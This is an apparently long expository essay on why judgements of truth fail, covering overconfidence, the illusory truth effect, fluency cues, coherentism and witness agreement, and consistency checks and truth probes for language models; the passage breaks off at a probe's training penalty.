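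Taking a test can also teach people how well they are likely to have done. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and four language models predicted their scores on tasks such as answering trivia questions and forecasting football results. Both tended to predict scores that were too high. When the researchers asked again afterwards, only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates. The study covered only four models, and newer ones may behave differently.

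### Survey answers that are not beliefs

Opinion polls can overstate how many people hold false beliefs. In one 2013 poll, more than a quarter of Americans said that Barack Obama was or might be the Antichrist, but that figure combines people who believed it with people who just wouldn't rule it out. Some respondents also give absurd answers for fun, and a strange question may encourage them.

Others answer to show support for their side. After Donald Trump's press secretary claimed record crowds for the 2017 inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of that inauguration and of Obama's in 2009, and asked which crowd was bigger. The 2009 crowd was obviously bigger, but 15% of Trump voters and 3% of Clinton voters chose the other photograph. Better-educated Republicans were more likely to choose it, which poor eyesight can't explain. They had probably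 heard about the controversy and recognised the picture. Supporters of both parties also describe the economy differently depending on who is in power, but their own economic behaviour doesn't seem to change to match.

In separate 2015 studies, John Bullock and colleagues and Markus Prior and colleagues paid people for correct answers to questions of political fact, to try to separate what people believed from what they said to support their party. In both studies, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed considerably. So surveys without payment overstate how much the two sides disagree about the facts, and probably how many people hold false beliefs about them.

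Paying respondents for correct answers is an imperfect test of what they believe, though. They earn the money by matching the researchers' answer key, so someone who thinks the researchers are biased has an incentive to give the answer he expects them to want. Money may also make people think harder, in which case the paid answer is a better judgement than their first one. And guessing can make people look better informed than they are, as well as worse, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

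### Whether the questions are fair

Even a sincere mistake may be poor evidence about ordinary judgement if the experimenter chose the question because people get it wrong. Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong when asked, presumably because New York has colder winters. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, pointed out that general-knowledge tests are likely to include a question like this, but not one comparing Berlin and Rome.

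They thought people answer such questions from cues they have learned. In West Germany in 1988/89, if only one of two large cities had a football team in the top division, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who relies on this cue and says she is 91% sure will be well calibrated across all such pairs. But she will be just as confident, and usually wrong, on a quiz made up mostly of exceptions.

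To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On average, they were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions and not at all on the cities. When they were certain, they were right 72% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 91% of the time on the cities. Neither warning students about overconfidence nor offering a prize for the best performance reduced it. If anything, the prize made some of them more confident without making them more accurate.

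Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were simply easier. Psychologists already knew that overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and tends to reverse on easy ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to address a related worry by picking 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were overconfident on these too. The researchers took this as evidence that selection, rather than subject matter, causes overconfidence. But critics could attribute the result to difficulty, since the 50 questions were both selected and hard.

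Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, had enough data to separate the two explanations. They collected 95 sets of results from questions that somebody had chosen (or whose origin was unclear) and 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined domain. All were general-knowledge questions with two possible answers.

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers correct | Overconfidence (points) |
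|---|---|---|---|
| UK survey, true-or-false statements | 83% | 68% | 15 |
| Konstanz students, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Konstanz students, random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 2000 review, 95 selected sets | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| 2000 review, 35 random sets | 73% | 72% | 1 |

Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard sets, on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones, so selection explains some of the overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but not all of it. They attributed much of the remainder to the way psychologists measure confidence. On a scale that starts at 50%, someone who is purely guessing can only misreport her confidence upwards, which makes people look overconfident on hard questions.

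Their case is persuasive for two-choice quizzes, but it doesn't obviously extend to Lin and Bier's experts, who gave ranges in answer to questions from real technical panels. Even where it holds, people still make many errors. On the random questions, they were well calibrated on average but got 28% wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a much more sweeping objection, aimed at experiments on reasoning. He argued that the rules of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions, so people's underlying ability to reason can't fall short of those rules. In his view, when participants seem to reason badly, they may have fallen for an illusion or lack some piece of education, or the experimenters may be wrong about the correct answer.

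Cohen thought the experimenters' answers were wrong in studies where people seemed to neglect base rates. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, where A is 19 times as common. A test that is right for 80% of patients with either disease indicates B. By the experimenters' calculation, the probability that the patient has A is still 19/23, or about 83%. Cohen sided with the participants, who would put the probability of B at 80%. In his view, the test gives information about this patient, while the base rate describes a population.

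Counting patients makes Cohen's answer hard to accept. Of 2,000 people in this position, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test indicates B for 460 of them, of whom 380 have A and 80 have B. If all 460 take the treatment for B, 380 get the wrong treatment. If they all take the treatment for A, only 80 do. Cohen was right that a base rate can mislead when a patient is unusual, but nothing in his example suggests that this patient is.

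Cohen's general argument has a similar weakness. A gambler who thinks that red is "due" after a run of black may still think so after careful reflection, but red is no more likely than before. If considered intuition were all that made a rule of reasoning correct, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with the gambler's rule. Experiments can therefore show that people reason badly, though Cohen had a good point that the experimenters' own reasoning also needs checking.

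### Whether most beliefs have to be true

Donald Davidson argued that there is a limit to how much of what people believe can be false. A linguist among people whose language no outsider has studied can observe which sentences they accept and when, but she doesn't yet know what the sentences mean or what the speakers believe. If they say "tula" when rain starts to fall, she could translate it as "it is raining", or as "it is dry" and conclude that they are wrong about the weather every time. Nothing they do supports the second translation. In Davidson's view, she has to start by assuming that they are mostly right about their surroundings, because otherwise she would have no basis for attributing any particular beliefs to them. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

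Davidson thought that people can't have a false belief about something without also having many true ones about it. If some ancient people believed that the Earth was flat, they must also have known many things about it, such as that they were standing on it. Otherwise it would be unclear what they were mistaken about.

One objection is that the linguist counts speakers as right when they agree with her, and she may be wrong too. Davidson replied by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world. This interpreter would have to use the same method and would find that the speakers mostly agreed with him, so their beliefs would mostly be true. Critics answered that such an interpreter might be possible without existing, and that it isn't clear how a merely possible interpreter shows anything about actual beliefs. Others reject the assumption that a good interpreter maximises agreement.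 If a speaker has only seen a straight stick half under water, it makes more sense to interpret him as falsely believing that it is bent.

Davidson also argued that the simplest beliefs are about whatever normally causes them, so a belief that rain normally causes is a belief about rain. This is probably the most convincing part of his argument, but it applies only to beliefs with such regular causes. People could be right about rain, sticks and lamps and still be wrong about the age of the Earth, or about God. The phrase "most beliefs" is also unclear, since someone who knows that a cat is smaller than a house also knows that it is smaller than two houses, three houses, and so on without end. Davidson's conclusion is therefore compatible with the argument from disagreement, which concerns the questions that his argument does not settle.

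### Judgements that find errors

To mark Egan's respondents wrong about the Oscar, someone had to know who won it. Disagreement can show that someone is wrong, but identifying the wrong answer takes a more accurate judgement. If Egan's answer key were itself wrong on 5% of the statements, and its mistakes were unrelated to the respondents' mistakes, the respondents' true error rate would be about 30% instead of 32%, so the finding would still hold. But if the key were wrong on 32% of the statements, the respondents could have been right every time and received the same score.

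The way people arrived at the two sets of answers rules out that second possibility, which the score alone can't do. Respondents relied on memory and took a median of eight minutes for the whole survey, while anyone who doubts the key can look up the 2022 winner in the Academy's records. People also make mistakes when they look things up, but on this kind of question it is much more reliable than memory.

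If someone concludes from such studies that most human judgements are false, that conclusion is itself a human judgement, and so are the answer keys behind it. The conclusion isn't contradictory, because it could be one of the exceptions, but the more widely it applies, the less reason there is to trust the studies that support it. "People often err" avoids this problem if it is a claim about particular questions and particular ways of answering them. For example, UK adults answering Egan's statements from memory were wrong about a third of the time, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

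## The cues people use to judge whether a claim is true

People rarely look up a claim before they accept or reject it. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh sort the cues people use instead into three kinds: how often claims are true in general, how it feels to read or hear this one, and whether it matches what they remember. In everyday life, each cue works better than guessing. But each also misleads people in a predictable direction, so people who rely on the same cue tend to make the same mistakes.

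### The tendency to believe

People lean towards believing claims they haven't seen before, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. In Brashier and Marsh's experiments, people rated such claims an average of 0.30 points above the midpoint between true and false on a six-point scale. This bias is reasonable if most of the claims people meet are true, because someone with no other evidence should go by the base rate. For example, a false story once went viral that couples in Ghana have to wear their wedding clothes to court to get divorced. Most readers know nothing about Ghanaian courts, so they have little else to go on.

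The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has a more radical explanation. He argues that people have to believe a claim to understand it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. In 1990, he and his colleagues taught people supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and told them straight afterwards whether each was true or false. If a tone interrupted people just after that, they tended to misremember false translations as true, but not true ones as false. In a later experiment, people read crime reports in which red print marked the false details. Those who had to search for digits while reading recommended prison terms that fitted those details.

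Photographs can strengthen the bias even when they provide no evidence for the claim. Eryn Newman and colleagues asked some people whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others whether he was dead. Both groups were more likely to say yes if they saw a portrait of him. An unrelated picture can have the opposite effect. People shown a picture of a lizard beside a claim about the mercury in thermometers leaned towards "false".

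### Telling lies from honest statements

Truth bias helps explain why people are so bad at detecting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in which people judged whether a speaker was lying. On average, 54% of the judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People believed 61% of honest statements and 53% of lies. So when someone believes a statement, the odds that it is honest rise by only about 15% (61/53 ≈ 1.15).

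A bias towards belief does much less harm outside the laboratory, where most statements are honest. Brashier and Marsh cite an estimate that people tell 1.65 lies a day on average, presumably a tiny share of what they say. If nine in ten statements were honest and people judged them as they did in these experiments, they would be right about 60% of the time. If they believed everyone, they would never catch a liar but would be right 90% of the time.

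Detecting lies is also different from judging whether claims are true, because honest people often say false things. Someone who could detect every lie would still believe a sincere friend who was wrong about the Oscars.

Language models seem to have a stronger truth bias than people. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and models. People were right 50 to 53% of the time and judged 59 to 64% of the messages honest. The models judged 67 to 99% honest, depending on the prompt and model. If half the messages in a test are lies, a judge who calls 99% of them honest can be right at most 51% of the time. When nobody asked GPT-4 about honesty, it did not raise the possibility of deception. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

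### Repetition and ease

Fluency is the ease with which a person processes a statement. It is perhaps the closest thing psychologists have measured to the "click" that William James described. Repeating a statement is one way to increase its fluency.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) ran the classic experiment on repetition, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions two weeks apart, they asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Few students were likely to know the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and a false one was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Students' belief in the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether or not they were true, while their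 ratings of the other statements stayed the same. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

Later studies have confirmed many times that people tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, recruited 608 people and tested them immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The effect appeared at every interval, with an average rating of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions.

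The best estimate of how much repetition makes statements seem truer comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after a correction for small studies with weak results, which seemed to be missing from the literature. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones.

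Lisa Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the facts. The statements contradicted either well-known facts ("Newton proposed the theory of relativity") or obscure ones, and after people had rated them, a quiz established which of the facts each person knew. Knowledge still matters, since people reject most claims that they know to be false.

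People can resist the effect of repetition if they think about truth early enough. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations in studies where people judged whether statements were true when they first saw them, compared with 0.47 when they just read or heard them. Brashier and Marsh found that judging truth early helped only people who had the relevant knowledge. When people were given cues at the first exposure that a statement was false, repetition on average made them believe it less. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

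Fluency is the usual explanation for all this and has some independent support. People are more likely to accept a rhyming aphorism than a version that doesn't rhyme, and find a claim more credible from a native speaker than from someone with a foreign accent. In one experiment, people who had just watched sad film clips no longer found claims truer in an easy-to-read font than in a hard one, perhaps because a bad mood makes people less willing to trust their feelings. But experiments that vary the contrast between print and background have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

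*Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency account with Gilbert's view that people simply believe whatever they read. One experiment seems to favour fluency. A week after reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, people were more inclined to believe that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed than to believe a new statement. If they had believed the first sentence and remembered it, they should have rejected the second. They seem to have forgotten the details and noticed only that crocodiles and sleep went together easily. However, Ye and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that repetition makes a claim more believable only when its meaning stays the same, so the question isn't settled.

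### Memory and Schwarz's five questions

Brashier and Marsh's third kind of cue is a match with memory. People recall relevant facts and accept the claim if it fits them. This works well when they know the facts and think of them in time. It fails when their memory is wrong, as with the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. It also fails when they have nothing to compare the claim with. More people accept the false claim that Ojos del Salado is the highest mountain in South America than the false claim that the Nile is the continent's longest river, because they know more about the Amazon than about Aconcagua. The same cue makes people reject surprising truths, such as that an octopus has three hearts.

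People can also remember where they heard something. In a 1992 experiment, Ian Begg and colleagues told people that everything one voice said was false. People believed a statement less than a new one if they remembered that it came from that voice, but more if they had forgotten the voice. A discredited source can therefore spread a false belief if people remember the claim but forget who made it.

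Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, says that people judge whether a claim is true by answering five questions. They can answer each one carefully, by looking for relevant information, or quickly, by relying on a feeling of ease.

| Question | Careful check | Quick impression | How the impression can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fit what I know? | Recall the relevant facts | It reads smoothly | A wrong detail that is nearly right can go unnoticed |
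| Is it coherent? | Compare its parts with one another | The story is easy to follow | A clearly told story can still be false |
| Is the source credible? | Look at the source's record | The name is easy to pronounce | Honest people can have difficult names |
| Do others believe it? | Read a survey or ask around | It sounds familiar | One person may have said it many times |
| Is there evidence? | Examine the evidence | It is easy to picture | A photograph can illustrate a claim without supporting it |

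A well-known trick question shows how first impressions can fail. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Hyunjin Song and Schwarz put this question to people after warning them that some questions might have no correct answer. Of those who read it in an easy font, 88% missed the mistake, compared with 52% of those who read it in a font that was hard to read. The hard font seems to have stopped the question from feeling familiar, even though it added no information about the Bible.

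Another experiment tested whether familiarity affects people's estimates of what others believe. Participants watched a recording of a group discussion. If they heard an opinion once, they estimated that 57% of people shared it. If three different speakers expressed it, the estimate was 72%. But if one speaker said it three times, they still estimated 67%, although the repetitions gave no new information about anyone else's views. People who rely on how easily they process a claim can be wrong about whether it is coherent or whether others agree with it. Whether coherence or real agreement is evidence of truth is a separate question.

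*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment in which people judged truth only by whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Irrelevant pictures had no effect. An explicit label may make it nearly as easy to consider the source carefully as to judge quickly, but statements in everyday life seldom come with one.

### When fluency is good evidence

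In most illusory truth experiments, repetition has nothing to do with truth, because the researchers repeat true and false statements alike. Anyone who uses fluency as a cue there is bound to look foolish. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it is a sound cue outside the laboratory. They start from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a statement is true given that it is fluent:

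P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and assume that false ones become as fluent as true ones. The probability that a fluent statement is true then equals the base rate, which is the share of those statements that are true. If more than half are true, a fluent statement is probably true. Reber and Unkelbach conclude that believing it is justified under Goldman's standard of reliability. However, they count anything better than chance as reliable, a lower threshold than most reliabilists would accept.

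Their example shows a problem with this argument. They suppose that 90 of 100 fluent statements are true and that people accept 60% of them, roughly the share in an earlier experiment. People then accept 54 true statements and reject 4 false ones, so they are right 58% of the time. If they accepted all 100, they would be right 90% of the time. And if statements that aren't fluent are also 90% true, knowing that a statement is fluent doesn't help people judge whether it is true.

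Reber and Unkelbach also have a better argument, which drops the assumption that true and false statements are equally fluent. Argentina has only one capital, but many other cities could be wrongly given as the answer. People are therefore likely to hear "Buenos Aires" named as the capital more often than "Lima" or "La Paz", and the true statement should become more fluent.

Suppose a person has met 1,000 statements, and that 60% of the true ones have become fluent but only 30% of the false ones. Learning that a statement is fluent then doubles the odds that it is true. The table compares this with a case where true and false statements are equally likely to be fluent, and with a case where propagandists repeat falsehoods more often than anyone repeats the truth.

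| Environment | Fluent and true | Fluent and false | Fluent statements that are true | Other statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% true, 50% of all statements fluent | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% true, true ones more often fluent | 540 | 30 | 95% | 84% |
| 10% true, true ones more often fluent | 60 | 270 | 18% | 6% |
| 10% true, false ones more often fluent | 30 | 540 | 5% | 16% |

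In the second row, fluency is informative and a fluent statement is very likely to be true. But most statements that aren't fluent are also true, so rejecting them because they feel strange would be a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach likewise say that their argument doesn't justify disbelief in new statements. In the third row, fluency is just as informative, yet more than four fifths of fluent statements are false. In the last row, fluency is evidence that a statement is false.

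A reviewer of their paper gave a more extreme version of the third row, covering every possible statement rather than only those a person has come across. If one in 1,000 statements is true, and a third of the true ones but only one in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent, then fluency multiplies the odds of truth by about 333. A fluent statement still has only about a one in four chance of being true.

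The row that best describes ordinary life depends on what people read and whom they listen to. Reber and Unkelbach point out that speakers usually say what they believe, and cite a study that checked statements about cancer on Wikipedia and in a professional database and found errors in fewer than 2% of them in both. They accept that advertising and political campaigns are exceptions. Their argument seems right for claims about facts such as the capital of Argentina, but a person who gets most of their news from one partisan source may be much closer to the last row on the subjects that source covers.

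People could adjust if they could tell which environment they were in. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained people on statements whose truth they knew. When the easily read ones were all false, people learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, and did the same with new statements. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the idea that people learn from their surroundings what repetition indicates. But they may not learn this without feedback. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was about the same size whatever proportion of the statements in a study were true.

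Truth itself may not make statements feel easier to read. In five experiments with 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that people read statements more easily when they knew them to be true than when they knew them to be false. When they didn't know, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. The feeling of ease therefore seems to depend on what a person already believes. This makes it a poor check on those beliefs, since someone who is confidently wrong about a claim will probably find it easy to read too.

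### What people mean by "true"

Two people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether a statement is true, because they may mean different things by "true". In *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues divide everyday thinking about truth into three questions: whether a statement could be true or false at all, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true. Their 2026 paper mainly proposes research, so it covers how people might differ in more detail than how many people hold each view.

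People are less willing to call a statement true or false if they think it is a matter of taste, or that nobody could ever find out whether it is true. Some people think moral claims are like scientific observations, while others think they only express attitudes. Someone in the second group may refuse to mark "abortion is immoral" as true or false, and more evidence about abortion wouldn't change that.

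On the second question, Oktar and colleagues borrow three theories from philosophy. Under the correspondence theory, the claim that a shop opens at nine is true if the shop does open at nine, so someone who thinks of truth this way would want to go and look. Under the coherence theory, the claim is true if it fits with a set of other beliefs, such as that shops on that street keep the same hours. Pragmatists hold that a claim is true if it stands up to scrutiny and reliably guides action, so they would want to know whether people who rely on it find the shop open. The three theories usually give the same result, but they can differ when a belief is useful or fits well with other beliefs but is inaccurate.

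Whether people assert something as true also depends on what they expect to happen if they say it. People say "birds lay eggs", though not every bird does, because it gives a listener roughly the right idea. Someone might tell a tourist that "these mushrooms kill" when the mushrooms are only mildly poisonous, because the warning will keep the tourist safe.

Oktar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Handley-Miner and others in which people knew exactly how accurate a set of statements was. They still judged the same statements true or false depending on whether the source was trying to inform or deceive. Some may have called an accurate statement false because they didn't want to endorse a deceptive source or give its listeners a wrong impression.

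This is a problem for anyone who builds an answer key by asking people whether statements are true. If one rater marks accuracy and another marks honesty, their labels can differ without either making a factual mistake. Clearer instructions would help, such as asking raters separately whether a statement is accurate and whether it is misleading. Oktar and colleagues suggest that language models, which have no direct perception of the world, could pick up such habits from human text and ratings. A model trained on labels from the rater who marks honesty might learn to call accurate statements false when their source seems dishonest.

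## What internal consistency shows about truth

People who judge a story by how easily it reads can miss a contradiction in it. Comparing every part with every other part can show that the story is consistent, but a consistent story can still be false.

Finding a contradiction is much more informative than finding none. If a witness says that a robber worked alone and later mentions the robber's partner, at least one of the statements is false, and a listener can see this without knowing anything else about the robbery. An account without contradictions can still be false. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. All of them are internally consistent, including the one with every answer wrong, but only one is entirely right.

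A contradiction doesn't show which claim is false, or how reliable the source is in general. An author who believes each of the 1,000 claims in her book, but admits in the preface that some are mistaken, has inconsistent beliefs even if about 990 of the claims are true. Consistency doesn't show that claims are true either, since a careful liar could avoid contradictions while making only false claims.

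### Coherence as a reason to believe

Philosophers who think consistency can justify beliefs usually mean coherence, a stronger condition that requires beliefs to support one another as well as avoid conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows from the others, but each is more likely if the other two are true. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence in roughly this way in 1946.

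Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that coherence justifies people's beliefs about the world. He proposed that whole systems of beliefs are justified first, and single beliefs only as members of them, to avoid the endless or circular chains of reasons that Sextus described. On his view, a system is more coherent if its beliefs have many strong connections, and less coherent if it splits into unrelated parts or contains unexplained anomalies. He didn't say how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

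One objection is that a good novel is coherent too. Lewis thought that however detailed a novel is, and however well its details fit together, this gives no reason to take it as fact. Many coherent novels also contradict one another, so if coherence were enough, people could be justified in believing any of them.

BonJour's reply relies on beliefs that people form involuntarily, such as the belief that the lamp is on when they look at it. People can't choose what they will see next the way a novelist chooses what goes into a novel. As Golovko summarises the argument, a system has to stay coherent over a long period while it keeps receiving input from reality, and this stability is the reason to think its beliefs are true. If most of them were false, new observations should keep conflicting with them.

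A person's beliefs differ from an ordinary novel mainly because the person observes the world. Critics added that a coherent system of beliefs can falsely include the claim that it receives input from observation, just as the narrator of a novel reports what he sees. BonJour himself later gave up coherentism.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Lewis and BonJour also disagreed about whether coherence can make claims credible when none has any credibility on its own. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche discusses the dispute using the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects.

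Suppose two witnesses each choose from ten suspects. Each names the right one half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If the witnesses are independent, both are right a quarter of the time. Both are wrong another quarter of the time, but they then name the same person only one time in nine, which is 1/36 of all cases. So they agree in 10 cases out of 36, and they are right in 9 of those 10.

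| Witnesses | Chance that one witness is right | Chance that they are right if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Right half the time, but the second copies the first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both guess at random | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independent, right one time in twenty | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The reports fit together perfectly in every row, so their coherence can't explain the differences between rows. A witness who copies or guesses adds no evidence. Even if twenty guessers happened to name the same suspect, the probability would still be 0.1. As Lewis argued, agreement can strengthen reports only if each is better than chance on its own.

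BonJour thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would point to the truth even if they were habitual liars. He seems to have been wrong, because agreement between witnesses who do worse than chance makes their claim less likely, as the last row shows. His view seems plausible partly because people who know nothing about a witness tend to treat her as equally likely to be a liar or a truth-teller. Erik Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that this assumption is generous. With ten suspects, such a witness would be right half the time, or five times as often as a guesser. To be no more reliable than a guesser, she would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

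BonJour is right in at least one case, though. Lewis's result requires the reports to be independent once the truth is fixed, as Roche notes. Suppose instead that the two witnesses are either both truth-tellers, with probability 0.1, or both liars who separately pick one of nine wrong names. Each report alone is no better than a guess. But truth-tellers always agree, while liars agree only one time in nine. The chance of two true matching reports is 0.1, and the chance of two false ones is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the reports are true from 0.1 to 0.5, and a third matching report would raise it to 0.9.

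One person's beliefs may be more like this case, since they depend on the same eyes and memory. But the calculation works only because the liars' answers vary. If the liars had settled on a name beforehand, they would agree every time, and the probability would stay at 0.1. Systematic errors have the same effect, even when nobody has coordinated their answers.

In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche argues that coherentism survives Lewis's point. Coherentists deny that a belief can be justified on its own, but they can accept that it may have some credibility on its own. This may well save coherentism as a theory of justification. It is less help to someone choosing a benchmark, who still has to find out whether the witnesses are better than chance and whether they tend to make different mistakes.

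Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that, on any measure of coherence, a more coherent set of claims sometimes deserves no more trust than a less coherent one, even when the claims come from independent witnesses who are all more reliable than chance.

For example, two villages might each have ten equally likely suspects for a robbery. In each village, one witness reports that the robber had a beard, another that he had a limp, and a third that he had a red car. One suspect in each village fits all three details. In the first village, two others fit two details and the remaining seven fit none. In the second, the other nine fit one detail each. If a witness is ten times more likely to report a detail when it is true than when it is false, each detail a suspect doesn't fit makes him ten times less likely to be guilty. With less reliable witnesses, that factor might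 be only two.

| Chance that the suspect who fits all three details is guilty | Factor of ten | Factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| First village | 83% | 35% |
| Second village | 92% | 31% |

The three details fit together more closely in the first village, so its reports seem more coherent. But they are more likely to be true than the second village's reports only if the witnesses are weak. A ranking by coherence alone would put the same village first in both columns, so it would be wrong in one of them.

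### Testing answers without an answer key

Contradictions are most useful as evidence when nobody knows the right answers. Chess engines play far better than people, so a human judge can rarely tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. But the judge does know that a position and its mirror image, with the colours swapped, should get the same evaluation. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers are unknown, and check whether a model's answers are related in that way.

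"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Mirroring a position shouldn't affect its evaluation, nor should rotating or reflecting a board without pawns. Mirroring changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting boards without pawns changed it by more than 0.05 in 20% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played.

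Such failures are rare, and random sampling can miss many of them. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large discrepancies. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Forecasts of the 100 metres world record shouldn't get slower from year to year. The most complex check used Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer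 both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| Rewording | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Change over time | 42% | 16% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% | 69% |

These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But in the last column, the instruction fixed one kind of inconsistency without improving the others. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to pass a particular check may learn little about its consistency in general.

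If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 60%, at least one figure is off by 10 points or more, but a perfectly consistent forecaster could be off by 40. The chess engine Leela gives contradictory evaluations and still beats every human player. The researchers' conclusion that forecasts with such contradictions are inherently unreliable therefore seems too strong.

Passing the consistency checks shows even less about whether the answers are true. A forecaster who answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would be consistent across opposite and reworded questions and would satisfy Bayes' rule. A chess engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess tests. Fluri and colleagues accept that finding no contradictions doesn't rule out mistakes.

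### Asking the same question again

The simplest consistency check is to repeat the question. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so a model that has no good basis for an answer may give a different one each time. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a version of this test in Nature. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats a wide spread across groups as a sign that the answers are made up. They designed it for arbitrary mistakes and did not expect it to catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

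Some invented figures show how much this limitation matters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives the correct answer to 700 of them every time, and the same false answer to another 100 every time. For the remaining 200, it picks at random from ten answers, one of which is right. If a user trusts only the answers that never vary, the results are as follows:

| Times the user asks each question | Questions with a constant answer | Constant answers that are true |
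|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 72.0% |
| 2 | 820 | 85.6% |
| 5 | 800 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 800 | 87.5% |

Asking a question twice removes most of the invented answers with little effort. By the fifth time they are practically gone, and asking again doesn't help. The 100 stable errors remain, and the user is more confident in them than before.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Another approach examines the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence, rather than the text it writes. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a pattern in those numbers that behaves as truth should. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes and tests their method.

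The researchers take pairs of opposite statements, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat", and train a small program, called a probe, to give each one a score between 0 and 1. Nobody labels the statements as true or false. Training minimises a penalty, which for a pair with scores *p* and *q* is:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

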